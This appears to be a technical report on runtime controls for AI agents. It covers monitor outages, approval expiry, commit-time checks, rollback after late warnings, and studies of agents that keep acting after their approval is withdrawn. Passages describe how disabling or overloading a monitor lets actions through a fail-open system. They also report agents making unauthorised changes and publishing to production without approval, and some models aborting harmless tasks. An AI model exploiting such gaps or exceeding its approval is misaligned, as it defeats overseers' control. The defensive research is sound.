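If the migration has a 1% chance of breaking a report that would cost $20,000 to repair, the expected harm is $200. Holding the migration for an hour might cost $10, so the runtime should hold it. A change to a comment in a test file might have a 5% chance of being wrong and cost $5 to fix, so the expected harm is 25 cents and the runtime can let it through.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's failure is unrelated to the action. If an attacker can overload the monitor, or the agent can shut it down, *p* is likely to be much higher during an outage than usual. A system that fails open would then allow the actions that the monitor is meant to catch. Failing closed removes the incentive to disable the monitor as a way to get harmful actions through, but it lets anyone who can disable the monitor stop all the agents that depend on it.

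Zhang and colleagues choose failing closed as the default, so a runtime that cannot complete a check should refuse or rebuild the missing state from scratch. A Microsoft specification for agent controls also provides for failing closed when the policy, the evidence or the processing of a verdict fails.

### What web caches do with old pages

Web caches store copies of pages to avoid fetching them again for every reader, and their designers have had to decide what to do with a copy that has expired. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) describes two settings that permit limited use of expired copies.

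One is called `stale-while-revalidate`. In Nottingham's example, a page stays fresh for 600 seconds, and for the next 30 seconds the cache may keep serving the old copy while it checks for a newer one in the background. If the check has not succeeded after 630 seconds, the next reader has to wait. The website's owner must tolerate the two periods added together. If both were 600 seconds, readers could get a page 20 minutes old.

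The other, `stale-if-error`, applies only when the check fails. In Nottingham's example, a copy is fresh for 600 seconds and can be used for another 1,200 if the check fails. If the cache checks at 900 seconds and the website returns an error, readers get the old copy. Once the copy is more than 1,800 seconds old, they get the error instead. Under both settings, the cache has to mark the copy as stale and give its age.

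For pages that need a stricter rule, the `must-revalidate` setting forbids the cache to use an expired copy without checking it first. If the cache cannot reach the website, it must return an error, according to the early version of the standard reproduced by Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia. The standard reserves this setting for cases in which skipping the check could cause a malfunction, such as a payment that silently fails. Another setting, `no-cache`, requires a check before every reuse, even if the copy has not expired.

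A runtime could treat approvals in the same four ways:

| Rule for the approval | Example of a suitable action |
|---|---|
| Use it briefly after expiry while the monitor rechecks | Editing a file under version control |
| Use it after expiry only if the monitor is down, up to a limit | Running tests in a disposable environment |
| Never use it after expiry | Changing a shared settings file |
| Recheck before every use | Deleting a database column |

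But an action can do more lasting damage than an old web page, which a cache can replace as soon as it gets the new one. At the pace of the opening example, the agent can finish 15 actions before a refusal arrives, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The first two rules therefore suit only actions that someone can reverse after a refusal. They also need an earlier approval, so they don't help when the first verdict never arrived.

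### What browsers do when they cannot check a certificate

Web browsers used a more permissive rule for years. When a browser queried an issuer's server to check whether a website's certificate was still valid and got no response, it usually connected anyway.

Browser makers had practical reasons for this. The servers were sometimes slow or down, and a hotel's wireless network might block them until the guest had logged in. If browsers had failed closed, trouble at one issuer could have made every website that used its certificates unreachable.

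But failing open made the check weakest against the attackers it was supposed to stop. An attacker who uses a stolen certificate to impersonate a website usually controls part of the victim's connection, and so can block the browser's query to the issuer. The browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

Engineers have since found ways to avoid asking at the last moment. With stapling, the website regularly fetches a signed, dated answer from the issuer and sends it with the certificate. Some certificates require this answer, and browsers that enforce the requirement refuse the connection if it is missing. Browser makers can also send lists of revoked certificates in advance.

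A runtime could use the idea behind stapling by getting a verdict shortly before the agent needs it and storing it with the pending action. If the monitor then went down for a minute, failing closed would be much less disruptive, because it would stop only the actions without a valid verdict.

### Watcher's rules for failed and slow reviews

Watcher, the product for reviewing coding agents, gives each review a time budget. If a review fails or runs out of time, Watcher applies a "failure decision" that the organisation has chosen: escalate to a person (the default), deny, or allow.

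When a review fails, Watcher first retries it if another attempt could help. According to Apollo Research, Watcher retries once by default after a server error or an empty grade. It does not retry after a timeout, because a second attempt would probably be just as slow, or after reaching a usage limit, because the limit would still apply.

Different faults lead to different results, even with the same settings:

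| What goes wrong | What Watcher does |
|---|---|
| One review returns a temporary error | Retries once, then applies the failure decision |
| One review takes too long | Applies the failure decision without a retry |
| The main grading model keeps failing | Lets the cheaper triage model keep approving low-risk calls and applies the failure decision to the rest |
| The server is repeatedly unreachable | Pauses grading for a minute and leaves decisions to the coding agent's own permission prompt |
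| Watcher's program on the developer's machine stops | Waits about ten seconds, then denies calls that need grading |
| Nobody has signed in on the machine | Leaves decisions to the coding agent's own permission prompt |

The ten-second wait applies once per outage, so later calls get a quick refusal. The wait can last up to two minutes while the program is starting or updating. These refusals happen only when the organisation has set Watcher to enforce its decisions, and they override the failure decision, even if that is "allow".

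An administrator could easily miss that under "allow", Watcher stops grading altogether when the main grading model keeps failing, and resumes only when that model recovers. Watcher normally continues to use triage during such a failure. But triage can only approve calls, and under "allow" the calls it does not approve would run anyway, so its score would make no difference. An agent acting every two seconds could take 300 ungraded actions in a ten-minute outage.

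The later review might miss those actions too. If all the risky calls in a session happened during the outage, none would have the score of 7 or more that a scheduled Deep Review requires. Apollo Research's *Client*, the manual for Watcher's program on developers' machines, states that Watcher records many of the calls it did not grade, along with the reason. An operator could use those records to find the affected sessions.

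The choice is harder with unattended agents because nobody is there to answer an escalation. Apollo Research's *Containers* includes sample settings for agents that run in containers, which are isolated software environments. These settings make Watcher deny calls that score 8 or more out of 10 but allow calls when grading fails, so during an outage even a call that would have scored 10 can run. The sample startup script is stricter and does not start the agent if Watcher's program isn't ready within about a minute.

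Apollo Research suggests "deny" for organisations that would rather have an outage stop the agent. That is the better choice for an agent with access to production systems. "Allow" may be reasonable for an agent that only runs tests in a disposable container.

Watcher handles broken rules more cautiously. If one command rule is invalid, the valid rules that deny commands or send them to a person still work, but Watcher stops approving commands by rule until someone fixes the fault. This can lead to extra reviews, but the broken rule might have restricted something that a broader rule approves.

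### Checking the approval as the action takes effect

A new verdict can also expire between the last check and the action. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which prevents this by combining the check and the action into a single step that nothing can interrupt. A database can do this by locking a record while it checks the approval and writes the change.

At that moment, the service needs one complete justification for the exact action. A justification has up to five parts:

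- an approval that is still in force and covers this action
- the facts that the approval relied on, which must still be true
- any earlier steps, which must be finished
- a match between the action that the owner approved and the one about to run
- a route that is still open, so that the action does not belong to a task that someone has cancelled

Rereading everything just before the action is not enough. Santos-Grueiro tested a program that reread both the approval and the record before sending a change. It caught approvals withdrawn before the reread but missed all those withdrawn between the reread and the change, while the single-step check caught both kinds.

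All the parts must also belong to the same justification. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 remains in force, but it was given for version 7.

| | Still in force? | Given for the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
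| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A runtime that checks the two conditions separately finds an approval in force and evidence that names the current version. Each check passes, and the change goes ahead, although no approval in force covers version 8. In logical notation, where *J* is a justification and *s* is a condition, the runtime has tested

∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *s*

when it should have tested

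∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* satisfies *s*

The first formula requires each condition to have some justification that satisfies it. The second requires a single justification that satisfies them all, which in the table means one row with two yeses. Santos-Grueiro's system enforces the second requirement by labelling each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to. This mix-up has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

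Under the rule, the runtime can still act after an approval lapses if another complete and current approval covers the same action. For example, if two managers have each approved the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In one test, agents sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain's standard approval component ran the second change anyway, while the protected version blocked it. The agent could have requested a new approval for the second change at version 8, or someone could have approved both changes as one action from the start.

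### When two services are involved

A database cannot lock an approval that another service controls. The approval service can instead issue a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action on one version of the record. The database checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the change.

The reservation remains valid for a short time even if someone withdraws the original approval after the reservation is issued. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. If τ is 300 milliseconds and ε is 1 millisecond, that is 302 milliseconds. A system that must honour every withdrawal immediately needs either cancellable reservations or a coordinated step across both services.

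Very short reservations may expire before workers can use them. In a desktop test with 16 workers inside one client program, almost no reservations could be used within 100 milliseconds because the program was too slow. When each worker ran as a separate process on cloud machines and changed a different record, more than 95% of actions finished in that time. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because the first change made the others out of date.

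Checking, reserving and writing together took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than one millisecond on average to the whole process. For someone who has no such check today, the full 47 to 57 milliseconds is the better guide to the delay. None of these figures includes the time a monitor would need to reach a new verdict.

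Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the system. The proofs show that every action the system lets through has a complete, valid justification at that moment, and that each reservation works only once and only for the action it names. The proofs assume that every protected action goes through the check, that the check and the effect are a single step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. For cases like the ticket, they also assume that the services issue honest evidence and never reuse an identifier.

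The proofs do not cover crashes, policy changes, or whether the software matches the model. Santos-Grueiro has not tested what happens when the approval service goes down, although the design should block actions in that case. The check also does not establish whether the monitor was right to approve the action.

### Approvals that wait for days

Human approvals need two time limits, one on how long a request may wait for an answer and one on how long the runtime may rely on that answer.

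Cloud providers already offer advice on waiting for approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that without a time limit, an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewer is away. It recommends passing unanswered requests to another reviewer and, if nobody replies, usually blocking the action. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an agent submits an expense claim and pauses for up to seven days. The sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If nobody answers within seven days, the task ends with an error and the claim is not approved.

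The sample code does not handle changes that happen during the wait. It checks that the amount is greater than zero, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the original claim without checking anything again. An approval on day six is within the limit, but by then someone may have corrected the amount or paid the claim by another route.

A better design would refresh the details when the reviewer opens the request, and check them again in the same step as the payment. If the amount had changed, the runtime would show the reviewer the difference and require a new approval. If the claim had already been paid, the runtime would cancel the request. The reviewer could take a week without making the approval less reliable, as long as the runtime could check every fact the approval depended on.

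For routine work, a reviewer may approve a type of action once and let similar actions run without further approval. AWS recommends limiting these standing approvals to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making sure someone can withdraw them. High-risk actions should need regular reconfirmation or be ineligible for standing approval. AWS advises against approving every future action of a given type without further limits, because that removes human oversight of those actions.

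### Does all this rechecking bring the delay back?

The runtime can run a check before every action and still keep the benefit of asynchronous review if it rechecks only what is quick to verify. A monitor may need 30 seconds to judge whether a migration is safe, but a database can compare a version number in milliseconds.

Take an agent that acts every two seconds. If every action also needed a 50-millisecond check of recorded facts, the agent would run 2.5% slower. Suppose that 2% of those checks found a change and the agent then had to wait 30 seconds for a new verdict. The average time per action would rise to 2.65 seconds:

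2 + 0.05 + (0.02 × 30) = 2.65

An hour's work would take about 80 minutes, or 16 hours if the agent waited for a full review every time. The 50-millisecond figure comes from services running on the same machine or in the same data centre, so checks across several outside services would probably take longer.

The runtime can avoid some of the remaining waits by renewing approvals early. If an approval lasts five minutes and a new verdict takes 30 seconds, the monitor can start the next review after four and a half minutes, while the agent keeps working under the old approval.

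Early renewal does not help much if the facts change faster than the monitor can evaluate them. Suppose relevant changes occur at random, every 20 seconds on average. A verdict that takes 30 seconds has a 22% chance of still being valid when it arrives (e^(−30/20)). The runtime would need four or five attempts on average, or more than two minutes, and the next action might take as long. The objection is right for such a system, and the runtime should stop requesting verdicts after a few attempts and use its fallback, unless it can prevent changes while the monitor decides, for example with a lease.

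## What should be done with a warning that arrives after the action?

The runtime should pause any work that depends on the action, contain the damage, undo what it can, compensate for what it cannot undo, and tell the people affected. The warning should stay active until someone clears it, because if it expired, the problem would remain and nobody would be looking for it.

### Why warnings should outlast approvals

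When an approval expires, the runtime no longer has a verdict, so the action goes back to "unknown". Suppose a monitor warns at 14:00 that an agent has written a working password into a shared file. If warnings also expired after five minutes, the file would count as "unknown" from 14:05, although anyone who opened it could still use the password.

Later changes are less likely to invalidate a warning than an approval. A warning usually depends on one fault, which few changes happen to fix, whereas a change in any of the many facts an approval usually depends on can make it wrong.

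*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a runtime that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Each human approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time, while violations stay on a permanent record.

The instructions that come with a warning go out of date. In the first section's password example, the warning was still right about the file but gave the wrong line. The runtime should therefore keep the finding and check the instructions against the current state before anyone follows them.

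*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests a reviewer in simulated fires, floods and storms. While an agent carries out a rescue action, the reviewer compares that action with the latest observation and proposes a replacement only if the action no longer fits. Adding the reviewer to a simple rule-based agent raised the share of value rescued from 0.19 to 0.37. With a better planner, the share rose only from 0.40 to 0.44.

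### When to clear a warning

Warnings that never expire can halt an agent. An agent that acts every two seconds completes 1,800 actions an hour. A monitor with auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would issue about seven false warnings an hour if it judged every action. If staff took half an hour to clear each one, three or four would be open at any moment. If nobody cleared them, nearly 60 would accumulate by the end of an eight-hour day, and people would be tempted to switch the warnings off.

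A workable rule is to clear a warning only when a person or program other than the warned agent establishes one of two things:

- **The fault has gone.** A check made after the repair confirms it. For the password, the file and its saved versions must no longer contain it, or the password must no longer work.
- **The warning was mistaken.** The monitor or a person finds evidence that the original verdict lacked, such as a record showing that the password was a dummy used for testing.

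A warning should stay open even if time has passed or the agent says it has fixed the problem. In Jarmak's design for coding agents, a verdict stays attached to the version it judged, and a correction produces a new version with a new identity, so the corrected file needs its own check.

The runtime can save staff work by rechecking open warnings automatically. A scanner could look for the password every minute and clear the warning once the password was gone. If the recheck were inconclusive, the warning would stay open and go to a person. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on AI agents, so the number of obsolete warnings it would leave is unknown.

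### How much a warning covers

A warning delays less work if it covers only what the fault could affect. If the danger would remain after a different agent took over, the warning should cover the object the agent acted on. If the agent would probably do the same thing elsewhere, the warning should cover its conduct. Sometimes it should cover both.

| Scope | Example | What to hold |
|---|---|---|
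| The single action | The agent copied a report into the wrong folder | The action's results and any work that used them |
| The object | A shared settings file names the wrong database | Any agent's use of that file |
| The agent's conduct | The agent followed instructions hidden in a web page | All the agent's work since it read the page |

A conduct warning may also apply to actions before the one that triggered it. If a page the agent read at action 5 caused a problem that the monitor detected at action 12, actions 6 to 11 also need checking. When the monitor cannot determine how far the problem extends, the runtime should start with the widest plausible scope and narrow it as evidence comes in, because a short pause is usually easier to correct than another 30 actions.

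An agent can be restricted without being stopped. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a guard that, once the agent has read any data, requires approval for actions that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded sessions, and the guard would have held the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have held 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Over 1,209 harmless sessions, the simpler rule needed 1,895 approvals and the guard needed nine more.

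### A wrong price at action 12

Suppose an agent is updating an online shop. At action 12, it sets the price of a coffee machine to £24 instead of £240. The agent acts every two seconds and the warning takes 30 seconds, so it arrives after action 27. Six of the 15 later actions depend on the wrong price:

| Action | What the agent did | Depends on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Calculated a price for the machine and a grinder together | 12 | Recalculate |
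| 16 | Saved that bundle price in the shop's database | 14 | Enter the correct price |
| 19 | Published a new price list | 12, 16 | Withdraw and replace it |
| 21 | Emailed the list to 40 trade customers | 19 | Send a correction |
| 24 | Booked an advertisement with the £24 price | 12 | Cancel it and pay any fee |
| 26 | Saved a note that the machine costs £24 | 12 | Delete the note |

Undoing only action 12 would restore the machine's price to £240 but leave the bundle too cheap, the advertisement booked and the wrong prices in 40 inboxes. The agent might also rely on the saved note later and change the price back to £24.

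*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists this kind of failure among eight ways an agent's outside effects can become inconsistent. In its example, an agent sends invitations that name a meeting room, and the system then cancels the reservation. The invitations still direct people to that room, even if the cancellation succeeded.

Undoing everything after action 11 would discard the nine actions that had nothing to do with the price, such as resizing photographs, and could not recall the email. Restarting the agent from a saved copy of its state could make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat a request to an outside service in slightly different words, so that the service treats it as new. The 40 customers might then get a second price list before anyone had corrected the first.

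### Finding the dependent actions

The runtime can find the six actions only if it has recorded what each action used. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing the effects of a false record in an agent's memory. The method builds a graph of what the agent read, concluded and did, then follows the links forward from the false record, so an action does not count as affected just because it came later.

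Some actions that the trace reaches may still be sound. Suppose that at action 17 the agent classed the coffee machine as a large parcel, citing both the altered product record and the manufacturer's weight. The trace would reach seven actions, but the manufacturer's weight supports action 17 on its own, so the agent can keep that action and repair only the other six.

Wang and colleagues' check for support is lenient because it keeps a whole step if the step has one sound source. A travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget can pass even if the sound source supports only the destination. A stricter check would match each part of the step with its evidence.

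In a test on 150 cases with known false memories, the method produced a correct answer in 85.3%, compared with 34.0% for deleting every memory the agent had retrieved and 40.7% for clearing its memory completely. But in 26.6% of the cases the method had repaired, the error returned when the agent ran again with the repaired memory. Rerunning nearly every kind of step cut that to 7.1%, but took about 24 model calls per case instead of six. The extra calls would be worthwhile for the shop, provided the rerun could not send emails or book advertisements.

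Missing records are a bigger problem. If the runtime did not record that the advertisement used the price, the trace would miss the advertisement. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests combining the dependencies the agent declared with the data accesses the runtime observed, and rechecking more widely when the effects are uncertain. It points to a database method that removes everything a change might affect, then restores whatever still has support. For actions in the outside world, the runtime could instead flag every doubtful action for review, since reversing a sound one could do new damage.

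Few systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. It argues that when an agent acts, the system has to link each effect to the records behind it, because nobody can trace unrecorded links later.

### From stopping to reporting

The runtime first holds action 28 and any other action that uses the coffee machine's price. If it cannot identify those actions, it should pause the whole agent, because the agent could take 30 more actions in a minute spent deciding. Next, the shop contains the damage by suspending sales of the machine and the bundle and pausing the advertisement. These steps are quick and easy to reverse, so the shop can take them before it has a full diagnosis.

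Before undoing an action, the runtime should check that it took effect. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a payment whose confirmation never arrives. If the runtime issues a refund without first checking with the payment service, it may refund a payment that never went through.

#### Undoing without erasing other people's work

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a saved copy, but someone else may have changed the original since the copy was saved. Suppose a colleague adds warranty terms to the coffee machine's record after action 12. Restoring the whole record from before action 12 would bring back the £240 price but erase the warranty terms.

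Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo only the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's in all four. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

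The researchers found a similar fault with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code. After a colleague had saved a newer change, the command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's change from the current history. These were small tests of cases the researchers had chosen, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often.

The runtime may also need to prepare for an undo before the action runs. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts. The first saves whatever an undo will need, the second performs the action, and the third reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database, because nothing could reconstruct it afterwards.

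In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. The runtime they built therefore lets the model act, shows the person the result and offers to reverse it. It also restricts the model's access to limit the damage from actions that cannot be reversed, such as sending an email.

GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can keep the change provisional until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Alternatively, it can make the change at once and have the model write a command to reverse it. This keeps the database available, but the command may be wrong, so GoEX first tries it on a small test copy. For web services, GoEX can store reversals that have worked before, and developers can limit the model to actions with a reversal they trust.

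Patil and colleagues describe a design but do not measure how often its reversals succeed. They also point out that late feedback gives an agent time to build on a mistake. The shop has this problem, and reversing action 12 alone would not solve it.

#### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle such sequences in 1987. They called it a saga. It divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ and pairs the steps with compensating actions C₁, C₂, and so on. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs

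C*ⱼ*, C*ⱼ*₋₁, …, C₁

It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that applies the same idea to AI agents, with compensating actions planned when the workflow is built.

In the shop, the runtime would work back from the note at action 26 to the price at action 12, skipping the nine unrelated actions. Containment prevents further sales at the wrong price in the meantime. A saga lets other users see and act on intermediate results before the whole task is finished, so compensation may not restore the original situation. The shop can cancel the advertisement but may still owe a fee, and it has to decide whether to honour any orders at £24.

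Compensation also cannot reverse what other people have done in response to the agent's action. A trade customer might read the email and cancel an order with another supplier before the correction arrives. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it.

An agent often cannot look up how to compensate for a tool's effects. Trofimov and Novikov examined the labels on 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The standard has four labels, which can mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, for example, but it has no label for specifying a compensating action. They also found that 26% of the tools had no labels. Developers therefore have to work out the compensation for each tool.

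#### Telling the people affected

The report should explain what happened, what the runtime repaired and what remains unrepaired. A full account usually has to wait for the repair, but people who can protect themselves need to know at once. For example, the owner of a leaked password should hear about the leak before anyone has traced every use of the password.

Reporting matters more when the agent has acted on another organisation's systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work in an environment it shares with others. The shop can correct its own database, but it needs the customers' cooperation to stop them from using the old price list.

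### Holding effects until the verdict arrives

Staging lets the agent keep working while the runtime holds back the outside effects of its actions. An email can stay in a queue, a web page can remain a draft, and a database change can stay provisional. Because actions commit later, a slow verdict from the monitor can still prevent their effects.

In the shop, the price list went out 16 seconds before the warning arrived, the email 12 seconds before, and the advertisement 6 seconds before. A 30-second hold on all three would have let the runtime cancel them. The repair would then have involved only the shop's own records and any sales made at the wrong price.

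A fixed hold releases an email without a verdict whenever the verdict takes longer than the hold. Suppose an agent sends 200 emails a day, and 95% of verdicts arrive within 30 seconds and 99% within two minutes. A 30-second hold would release about ten emails a day without a verdict, and a two-minute hold about two. The runtime could instead keep every email until its verdict arrives. Review would then block the email, but the agent could do other work in the meantime.

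Chen and colleagues' Cordon holds effects until it has checked the whole task. It makes file changes in a private copy, so the agent can build on its own work without changing the real files. It queues messages and other outside actions. When the task is ready, Cordon checks how the results depend on one another and whether the user's wishes, the agent's permissions and the policy still allow them. It then releases or discards the effects.

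The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks of their own, and it stopped all of them before they took effect. Test versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon could also undo changes to local files in about four milliseconds, but once it has released an outside effect, it too has to rely on compensation. Tasks that the researchers did not design might well get past its rules.

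Staging is harder when the agent needs the real result to continue. An agent cannot put a flight's booking reference in an itinerary while the booking is still in a queue. Some services offer a provisional reservation that expires unless the customer confirms it, which gives the monitor time to respond. The runtime must then also hold any messages that depend on the reservation, or it will repeat the mistake made with the meeting-room invitations.

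### Should the agent repair its own mistake?

The warned agent knows what it did and can start repairs immediately, but it may still have the belief that caused the mistake. In the shop, an agent that relied on its saved note could set the price to £24 again when trying to correct it. If the warning concerns deliberate misconduct, the agent could also use the repair to hide evidence.

Agents are not especially good at repairs even when they have no such motive. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 computer tasks in which an agent had already caused harm, such as sharing employees' data in a public channel. The researchers describe its unaided repairs as slow, unsafe and poorly matched to what people wanted. In a second set-up, Claude wrote ten plans, and another model trained on human preferences chose one.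 Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair to an unaided one 67% of the time.

The people who judged written repair plans tended to prefer quick, targeted plans to thorough ones, though they often disagreed. Quick, targeted plans suit containment but could leave the shop with a wrong bundle price or a misleading note. The runtime should therefore check a repair against the list of dependent actions, even if the plan seems convincing.

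An agent can take part in the repair without controlling it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a return to an earlier state and must give a reason, but the request itself cannot change anything. *POLAR* describes another system, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of actions and reverses them. The runtime also needs to keep backups out of the warned agent's reach. Jarmak describes an incident in which a database and its recovery data were accessible from the same place, so one failure could destroy both.

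If a mistake is limited to one action or object, the agent could propose a repair and the runtime could carry it out after a new check. The check is needed because a wrong repair, such as cancelling the wrong advertisement, would be another mistake. If the warning is about the agent's conduct, the runtime should suspend the agent and withdraw its access, and a person or a separate agent should do the repair. If the original agent later resumes, it should keep a record of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores the agent and its working environment to an earlier point while preserving information about the failed attempt.

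## Do AI agents respond correctly to advisories that arrive while they work?

Some AI agents respond correctly if the advisory states plainly what has changed and arrives before they act. In the most direct test so far, timely notices prevented nearly every unauthorised change by three AI models and a smaller share by two others. Agents do much worse when they have to discover a change themselves, judge how old their information is, or fit a late report into work they have already started.

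### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

Santos-Grueiro, who proposed commit-time authorization, also studied what agents do without it. Five models worked through 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change on a test service. Their instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on, such as a record's version.

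Each model faced 36 of these changes in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation step. In the third, it received no notice but had a tool for checking whether its approval still held. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
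|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's cybersecurity filter blocked many requests. The remaining runs are not a random sample, so Fable's figures are less reliable than the others.

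In the 36 runs without a signal, an agent often had no way to know that it had lost permission. In 14 of them, though, it could have found out by rereading something with its ordinary tools. Gemma still made the unauthorised change in 13 of those 14 runs, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in nine and GPT in eight. Fable made it in six of the 11 runs in which its provider returned a response.

Timing, rather than disobedience, explains most of Qwen's failures with notices. In 12 of the 15, it had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which the agent had behaved identically up to the change and the notice came before any attempt to write. In those pairs, unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 for Qwen, from 32 to 8 for Gemma, and to zero for the other three models.

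After a notice, the agent sometimes found an authorised way to finish, such as working from the new version of the record. GPT did this in 11 runs and Sonnet in eight. In most of the other runs, no authorised way to finish remained, so stopping was the right response.

GPT checked the status tool in nearly every run and almost stopped making unauthorised changes, while Sonnet checked it in a third of its runs and improved much less. A monitor that posts its verdicts where the agent can look them up will likewise help less if the agent rarely checks.

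These notices were ideal because they were true and explicit and came between the preparation and the change. The monitor in the opening example runs 30 seconds behind, so it would usually miss that interval.

An agent can also be too ready to stop. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro told the models outright when a record was no longer valid, then made them choose between going ahead and aborting. Qwen went ahead with 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT went ahead with four, but it aborted all 54 harmless control cases. It gave the need for another check as its reason, but the test did not allow one. Sonnet and Gemma never used an invalid record, but each aborted more than half the harmless cases.

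### Publishing code after the approval has gone

In the same study, coding agents fixed two old bugs in the software library Requests and published the result. The agents needed approval to publish to production, the live version. They had separate approval for staging, a test version, and were instructed to publish there if they lost the production approval.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts under each condition, which gives 12 runs per row:

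| Production approval | Does the release service check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in force | Yes | 12 published to production |
| Disappears without a signal | No | 12 published to production without approval |
| Disappears without a signal | Yes | 11 published to staging, one stopped |
| Disappears visibly | Yes | 12 published to staging |

None of these agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. All the code passed its tests, so an ordinary measure of success would have counted the 12 unauthorised releases as full successes. The enforced check stopped every such release, but its refusal also included an instruction to look for another route. Qwen and Gemma published in only two of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed to finish the work, so their results show little about how they handle a lost approval.

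### Late reports from other agents

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that hand parts of a task to sub-agents and keep working while they wait for the results. None of the messages was a safety warning, but late results and late warnings both require the agent to work out which parts of its work are affected.

Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks delivers one key message at a chosen point. In one task, an agent negotiating a purchase has already saved a new agreement at $42 when an older offer arrives, and the agent should ignore the old terms. In another, the authoritative details of an invoice arrive after the agent has checked its summary table, and the agent has to correct the table.

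The score gives equal weight to the agent's process, *P*, and the outcome, *Q*:

score = 100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

The process part of the score covers up to four requirements: making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding forbidden changes and repeating the right checks. In one run, an agent added requirements that arrived late to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three process requirements that applied and reached the right outcome, so it scored 83.3.

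The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. The tasks were solvable, since programs written with knowledge of the correct response scored between 96 and 99. Agents averaged 40.2 when the message was out of date, 29.1 when it was late but authoritative, and only 8.6 when it repeated an earlier one. The last result is worrying because an advisory can also arrive twice. These averages include zeros for runs in which the agent finished before the message arrived.

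All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time (an average success rate of 26.0%) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). The sub-agents ran again each time, so some of the difference may come from variation in their work rather than from the timing.

One remedy is to tell the agent to rebuild its remaining plan after every message. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with three agents, scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. They did not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gains may have been small because the agents ignored the instruction or because replanning doesn't help much.

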